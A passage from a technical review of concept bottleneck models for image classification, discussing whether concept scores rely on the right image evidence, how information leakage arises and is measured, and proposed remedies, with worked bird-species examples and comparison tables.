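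For the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the part a concept describes lowered that concept's score by 0.034 on average. That drop was 0.017 larger than from blurring a random area and 0.003 larger than from blurring an unrelated part. Blurring the described part also changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, but a person reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

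The scores of the model with 33 × 33 patches dropped sharply, by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. But blurring the head lowered them by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for other parts, which again indicates that the model relied on the head.

The two models' figures are not directly comparable because their scales, networks and image preparation differ. A probability near 1 can also change little when the network's internal score changes a lot. If the internal score for a concept falls from 4.6 to 2.9, the probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. Blurring may also leave a part's average colour intact, and many CUB concepts are colours. Neither the probability scale nor the remaining colour explains why blurring an unrelated part had nearly the same effect, which is the stronger evidence that the scores depend little on the named part.

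### Remedies that target the evidence

The audit's comparison suggests per-image labels as a remedy, but the locally restricted model's concept accuracy was 74.8% when measured against them, compared with 90.4% when it was trained and tested on class-level labels. The class-level figure is less meaningful, because a model can score well on that test by recognizing the class and recalling its concept labels.

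Per-image labels may not fully prevent lookup either. A concept embedding model trained on them matched 80% of the per-image labels but 84% of the class-level labels, which it had never seen. It may have averaged out the workers' errors or learned what is typical of each species. Testing it only on images whose attributes differ from their species' list, as Jayaraman and colleagues did with their hard-seen sets, would help separate these explanations.

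Other remedies try to tie each concept score to a location in the image. Huang and colleagues used part prototypes, similar to those in the Attribute Prototype Network, and added a training penalty to keep the network's internal feature map aligned with the image.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, tackled the problem for models without human concept labels. In these models, a language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, helps to determine which are present. Their method works in three steps:

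1. It cuts the image into patches and uses CLIP to select the few concepts that best match each patch.
2. It learns one prototype per concept, using the selected concepts to steer each prototype towards suitable patches.
3. For each concept, it compares a map of how much each patch influences the score with a map of how closely each patch resembles the prototype. A training penalty, the locality loss, pushes the two maps to agree.

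They compared it on CUB with LfCBM, a standard concept bottleneck model, and with VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to draw boxes around concepts in the images.

| Measure | LfCBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.2% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Most active area contains the right part | 65.3% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
| Share of concept score left after deleting the part | 87.2% | 90.4% | 79.3% |

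VLG-CBM had the best species accuracy but the worst localization, even though it was trained with boxes around the concepts. A box can help establish that a concept is present without forcing the network to use what is inside it. The localization gap was larger on photographs of cars, where the active area contained the right part 71.6% of the time for the locality-aware model and 20.9% for VLG-CBM.

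The improvement in location partly reflects the training objective, because Jeon and colleagues measured it with Grad-CAM, which computes almost the same influence map that the locality loss adjusts. The deletion test is more independent because it removes the part's pixels. After deletion, the locality-aware model kept 79% of its score on CUB and 88% on a set of animal photographs. Some of the remaining score may be a baseline that the model would give without any evidence, but deleting the part still had a modest effect.

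Jeon and colleagues list their method's dependence on CLIP as a limitation because CLIP has biases and is not designed to identify fine details. If CLIP matches "yellow wing" to a patch of yellow head, the method can learn that error. Saralajew and colleagues object more generally to remedies that rely on deep feature maps, because the features at a wing's position may contain information from the head. Aligning a score with that position therefore does not guarantee that the score depends on the wing. They avoid this problem by using small patches, but lose concepts that need a larger view.

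A less demanding option is to weight the training errors differently. Heidemann and colleagues found this promising in initial tests for reducing confusion between correlated concepts. It can only help if some training images show one concept without the other.

### What wrong evidence does to correction by a person

Suppose a model's "curved beak" score actually responds to features of the whole bird. The label predictor then learns to treat a high score as evidence of certain species. If someone inspects the beak and changes the score to match, the label predictor still uses the new value as if it described the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues argue that this undermines correction, though they tested only whether the scores respond to the right evidence and did not test corrections.

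Wrong evidence can also make a single mistake affect many concepts. If a shadow on the head makes a bird look like another species, all the scores that depend on the head can shift towards the concepts listed for that species. If the two species differ on 17 concepts, correcting one leaves up to 16 that still favour the wrong bird. This may be one reason why Koh and colleagues had to correct several concepts before bird recognition improved much. Another reason they give is that they corrected the concepts in random order, and many were probably irrelevant.

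Koh and colleagues found that correcting predicted concepts helped independently trained models most, because their label predictors had learned from true concept values. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) likewise describes joint training as improving accuracy before any correction but making corrections less effective. Independent training does not stop the concept predictor from using the wrong evidence, though, because that predictor learns from the same labels.

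CUB experiments can make correcting concepts look more reliable than it would be in use. Koh and colleagues simulated a person who replaced predicted concepts with values from the species list, but only for parts visible in the photograph. They call the results optimistic because real people make mistakes and birds of one species can differ. A birdwatcher looking at a dull-coloured female would correctly answer "no" to "red breast" even if the list, based mostly on photographs of males, has "yes". The label predictor learned that this species has a red breast, so the accurate answer would count against the correct species.

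## Is leakage in concept bottleneck models the same fault?

Correcting a concept can also go wrong even when its score depends on the right part of the image. The score may contain information about the final label beyond what the named concept means, and the label predictor may have learned to use it. This extra information is called leakage, and it can also pass through concept embeddings.

### Two species with red wings

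Male northern cardinals and male summer tanagers both have red wings. Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to tell them apart using a single concept, "red wing". The true value is 1 for both species, so a label predictor given the true values can only guess and gets half of the birds right.

Suppose the concept predictor gives every cardinal a score of 0.91 for red wings and every tanager a score of 0.97. Both scores round to "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. But the label predictor can classify every bird correctly by learning to call any bird above 0.94 a tanager. A person reading the scores would learn only that both birds have red wings.

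Real scores vary from image to image. In log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the two scores are 2.31 and 3.48. If each species' scores scatter around its value with a standard deviation of 0.58, a cut-off halfway between the two values still identifies the species of 84% of the birds.

Much smaller differences are enough to distinguish the species when there are many concepts. If the species' average scores on one concept differ by 0.3 standard deviations, that concept alone correctly identifies the species of 56% of the birds. With 112 such concepts, the usual number for CUB, the scores together correctly identify 94% if they vary independently.

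Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a person confirms that a cardinal's wing is red by setting the score to 1, the score rises above 0.94 and the model changes its answer to tanager.

### Where the extra information is

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*) uses mutual information to separate two forms of leakage. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Here $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's score for it, and $Y$ is the label.

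Task leakage means a concept's score contains more information about the label than the true concept does, or $I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$. In the bird example, the true concept "red wing" contains 0 bits of information about the species, while its score contains 1 bit, or about 0.49 bits if the scores scatter.

Inter-concept leakage means that a concept's predicted score carries more information about another concept than its true value does, or $I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$. Of the two birds, only the cardinal has a black face. The true value of "red wing" can't be used to tell which bird has the black face, but the difference between the scores 0.91 and 0.97 can. The same difference in scores therefore produces both forms of leakage.

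Some models can also carry information outside the concept scores, as in the embeddings where the October 2026 audit found extra species information. Others add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that the label predictor receives along with the concepts.

### How it gets there

Joint training can create leakage because it adjusts the concept scores to reduce the category error as well as the concept error. Suppose cardinals and tanagers both start with a "red wing" score of 0.95. The concept error for a bird with red wings is $-\ln$ of the score, or 0.051. Moving the cardinals to 0.91 and the tanagers to 0.97 raises the average concept error to 0.062, but the category error can fall from 0.69, the value for guessing between two species, to nearly zero. The weight $\lambda$ on the concept error would have to exceed 60 to stop this change from lowering the total error.

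Leakage can occur even if the category error never reaches the concept predictor, though. In sequential training, the label predictor learns from finished concept scores and can use any differences among them. If tanagers' wings are a more uniform red, for example, the concept predictor may be more confident that they are red. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage in sequentially trained models, using a test in which only two concepts were active. Their 2021 paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, concludes that learned concepts encode information beyond their definitions and that the natural countermeasures do not fully work.

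Independent training leaves little opportunity for leakage, because the label predictor is trained only on the true concept values, 0 and 1, and so can't learn a cut-off at 0.94. Espinosa Zarlenga treats independently trained models with one score per concept as the standard example of minimal leakage.

In some recent models, the concept names make almost no difference to accuracy. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, examined models that compute the concept scores as $W_c f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is a list of image features, and the label scores as $W_f W_c f(x)$. The product $W_f W_c$ is a single weight matrix, so these models are linear classifiers on the features. If there are at least as many concepts as features and $W_c$ has full rank, the model can reproduce any such classifier. Models of this type exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories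 when the concepts were random strings of letters, and also when they were terms from Roman law.

Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step between the features and the concepts, so that the two tables no longer merge into one. This makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but it can't fully prevent leakage, because researchers first described leakage in Koh and colleagues' models, which already had non-linear concept predictors.

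### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores $\hat{c}$ give about the label $y$ when the true concepts $c$ are already known:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat{c},c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. To estimate the leakage, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's average error minus the second's, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label.

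Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 features per example. The first $b$ features determined the concepts and the others supplied the leaked information, so leakage should fall as $b$ rises. The estimates fell in nearly all settings, most consistently when the classifiers were XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. A few estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. Makonnen and colleagues attribute these to noise and limits of the implementation. They also found the behaviour they expected in jointly trained concept models, but call those tests preliminary and leave real datasets to later work.

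*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, reports two other published measures, corresponding to task leakage and inter-concept leakage. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept provides about the label, beyond what the concept's true value provides, averaged over concepts. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts provide about each other, averaged over pairs. Its figures come from a single training run per design.

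| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model looks almost free of leakage because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Both measures cover only information in the concept predictions, so a model that bypasses its concepts altogether gets an excellent score.

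### Hard concepts and minimal bottlenecks

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, which removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. Makonnen and colleagues note that Mahinpei's group still found leakage with these "hard" concepts, though less of it. The remaining leakage can come from the concept predictor's errors. If the predictor answers "yes" for 95% of the tanagers and only 80% of the cardinals, then guessing "tanager" after a "yes" and "cardinal" after a "no" is right 57.5% of the time, while true values would give 50%.

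Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to a list of concepts that is insufficient for predicting the label and a concept predictor that isn't expressive enough. To address the second cause, they developed a model that predicts hard concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. The model passes on yes-or-no values instead of decimals, but it deliberately uses correlations between concepts, as Wang and Mori did in 2010. If red bellies usually accompany red wings, a "yes" for the belly makes a "yes" for the wing more likely, even for a bird with a red belly and brown wings.

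Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard design has a more basic flaw. Training requires concept $j$ to be predictable from its assigned number $z_j$, but doesn't require $z_j$ to exclude other information. In the worst case, $z_j$ could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

Their "minimal" model adds a penalty that works in the opposite direction, making $z_j$ predictable from the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is the squared distance between the network's output and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the output. In the bird example, the penalty pulls cardinals and tanagers towards the same value. If a gap of 0.1 remained between them, the noise would hide it, and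 a cut-off could classify only 52% of the birds correctly.

Almudévar and colleagues measured the effect by leaving some properties off the concept list and testing how much information about them remained in each model's internal representation. The table gives the share of the uncertainty about an omitted property that the representation removes beyond what the listed concepts explain. MPI3D contains images of objects on a robotic arm, and the label is the object's shape.

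| Model | Omitted information, MPI3D | Label accuracy, MPI3D | Omitted information, CUB | Label accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Hard concepts, predicted in turn | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

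Leakage is clearest in the MPI3D results. Every concept model predicted the listed concepts perfectly, so concept accuracy did not reveal the leakage. The standard model also got 99.9% of the shapes right, but models that could use little besides the listed concepts got only about a quarter right. Most of the standard model's accuracy therefore came from information that its concepts do not name.

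The standard model also retained information about orientation in Shapes3D, another set of artificial images, though orientation was unrelated to the label. Its representation removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, while the minimal model's removed none. Networks don't automatically discard irrelevant information, so training the concept predictor separately doesn't guarantee that its scores reflect only the concept.

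The low CUB figures should be read more cautiously. If every photograph of a species has the same concept values, a dozen groups of concepts nearly identify the species, and therefore the omitted attributes. Little uncertainty about those attributes then remains for a representation to remove, whatever it contains. The same holds for AwA2, where all the labels are class-level and every model scored below 2%.

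Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts sometimes increased the standard model's error. Corrections helped minimal models with a weak or medium penalty the most. On AwA2, all the designs responded almost identically to corrections.

### Is some leakage harmless or necessary?

Minimal bottlenecks and hard concepts lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists nearly always are. For example, a model needs the concept "scales" to recognize a reptile. If nobody included it, a model without leakage cannot use the scales in the picture. People rarely know in advance which concepts a task will require, and labelling more of them for every image is expensive.

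He proposes a category of "benign leakage" with two conditions:

- Sufficiency: the leaked part supplies the label information that the listed concepts lack.
- Localization: the information about each concept is in the part of the representation that a correction changes.

To encourage both, he adds a training penalty equal to the model's label prediction error when every concept is set to its true value. This trains the label predictor to use corrected concepts together with its other inputs.

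For the main test, Espinosa Zarlenga reduced CUB to 22 concepts. He compared an independently trained model, which has almost no leakage, with a model with the extra penalty and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers.

| Measure | Independent model | Side channel with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Top-five weights shared with the independent model | 4.45 (another run of the same model) | 4.31 |

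The last row compares the five largest weights that each label predictor uses for a species. The model with the side channel relied on nearly the same concepts as the independent one. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.01, and such models sometimes stopped responding usefully to corrections. With the penalty, they became accurate and correctable. Leakage therefore does not always ruin corrections, which also explains why concept embedding models can respond well to them. Setting "red wing" to "yes" swaps one embedding for another that the model computed from the same image, so the extra information survives.

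The evidence that the model's reasoning stays readable is weaker. If the inputs are independent and have the same spread, 500 weights of 0.1 contribute as much to the variation in a score as five weights of 1. A side channel can therefore matter greatly without appearing among the top five, and the rise from 47.6% to 73.3% shows that this one did matter.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if concepts are missing. But a reader can still recompute a leak-free model's predicted species from the 22 scores, even though the prediction is often wrong. With a side channel, the scores may not determine the prediction, in which case the reader can't work out why the model chose one species over another. Whether the leakage is harmless therefore depends on whether someone wants accurate predictions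 they can correct or scores that fully account for the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga also grants that leakage may badly affect corrections when the images differ from those in training.

### Leakage compared with the wrong evidence

Researchers disagree about whether leakage should be classed with the older fault. Makonnen and colleagues call it an instance of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an unintended cue that works on the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but he distinguishes the two because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. His own account of leakage nevertheless begins with Margeloiu and colleagues' saliency maps, which they used to test where in the image the evidence came from.

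Each fault can occur without the other. Suppose a "red wing" classifier looks only at the bird's head, recognizes the species, and outputs exactly 1 if the species has red wings and 0 if it doesn't. With class-level labels, the score always equals the true concept value, so every measure of leakage is zero. But the classifier still uses the wrong evidence, and it would give a high score to a cardinal whose wings had been dyed black.

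Conversely, the scores of 0.91 and 0.97 could depend entirely on the wing, if tanagers' wings are a more even red. Blurring the wing would then lower the scores, and blurring the head would not change them. The label predictor could still use the difference between the scores to identify the species, so leakage would occur even though the scores were based on the right evidence.

Inter-concept leakage is the form of leakage closest to the fault in attribute classifiers. If a "furry" classifier has learned "brown", its score gives more information about brownness than true fur does. In the earlier worked example, 90 of the 100 training images were either both brown and furry or neither. True fur then gives 0.53 bits of information about brownness, while a "furry" score that simply reports colour gives 1 bit, so the measured leak is 0.47 bits.

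If the training images had no exceptions, the true fur label would also give 1 bit of information about colour, and the measured leak would be zero even though the classifier detected only colour. On new categories where fur and colour are unrelated, the measured leak would be 1 bit. Measuring inter-concept leakage on images like the training ones can therefore miss the worst cases of classifiers learning correlated context instead of the named property.

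| Problem | What the score or embedding carries | How it enters | Test that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong evidence | A correlated cue in place of the property | Labels that fit both the cue and the property | Images where cue and property separate, or blurring the named part | Labels for individual images, exceptions in training, small patches |
| Task leakage | Label information in the decimals | Category error, or a label predictor trained on soft scores | Predicting the label from true concepts, with and without the scores | Independent training, hard concepts, minimal bottlenecks |
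| Inter-concept leakage | Information about another concept | Correlated concepts and shared image features | Comparing the links between scores with those between true values | Exceptions in training, minimal bottlenecks |
| Leakage beside the scores | Any information in the image | Embeddings or side channels | Predicting the label from the embedding or side channel | Removing the channel, or training with true concept values to keep it correctable |

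The remedies for leakage do little about wrong evidence. A minimal bottleneck pulls the "furry" score towards 3 for every image labelled "furry" and towards −3 for every other image. If the furry animals in training are all brown and the others are not, a perfect brown detector satisfies this penalty. Rounding the score to "yes" or "no" doesn't change what produced it. Conversely, limiting a score to a small patch over the wing removes information from the head but can still leave leakage, because the score can reflect slight differences in the wing's shade of red.

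### What the attribute researchers anticipated

In 2009, Farhadi and colleagues tested for wrong evidence by comparing the correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" predictions with the true correlation. The modern measure of inter-concept leakage makes the same comparison with mutual information instead of correlation. They also tested on new categories, which avoided the blind spot that appears when the test images have the same correlations as the training images. Feature competition, which Jayaraman and colleagues aimed for in 2014, is also a plausible aim for concept predictors with inter-concept leakage.

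The attribute researchers did not anticipate that category labels would reshape the attribute scores. Each attribute classifier learned only from its own attribute's labels, and Direct Attribute Prediction had no label predictor that could learn to distinguish an attribute score of 0.91 from one of 0.97. Wang and Mori's model came closest to joint training, but its attribute classifiers still learned from attribute labels.

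One of Farhadi and colleagues' results looks like leakage in retrospect. Their attribute scores identified aYahoo objects far better when fed to a trained classifier than when matched to written descriptions. Like the label predictor in sequential training, the classifier could use any information in the scores, including information unrelated to the attributes' names. But it also had photographs to learn from, so the gap doesn't measure leakage.

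### Resemblance and influence

These similarities don't show that the attribute papers influenced the research on leakage. Some concept bottleneck papers cite the earlier work, but for the design of the models. Makonnen and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, mention Lampert's work when they introduce concept bottleneck models, along with a 2009 paper by Kumar and colleagues. For leakage, they cite papers from 2021 and 2022 by Margeloiu, Mahinpei and Havasi and their colleagues.

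Espinosa Zarlenga's paper cites none of the attribute papers that described or treated the fault, including those by Farhadi and colleagues, Jayaraman and colleagues, and Lampert and colleagues (2009). It does cite the CUB and SUN attribute datasets and a comparison of zero-shot methods. Almudévar and colleagues also use CUB and AwA2, and they trace leakage to the 2021 papers.

A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, since ideas also spread through textbooks, colleagues and later papers. But the datasets are a definite link, because concept bottleneck researchers still use CUB and the animal attribute table, which came from attribute research.
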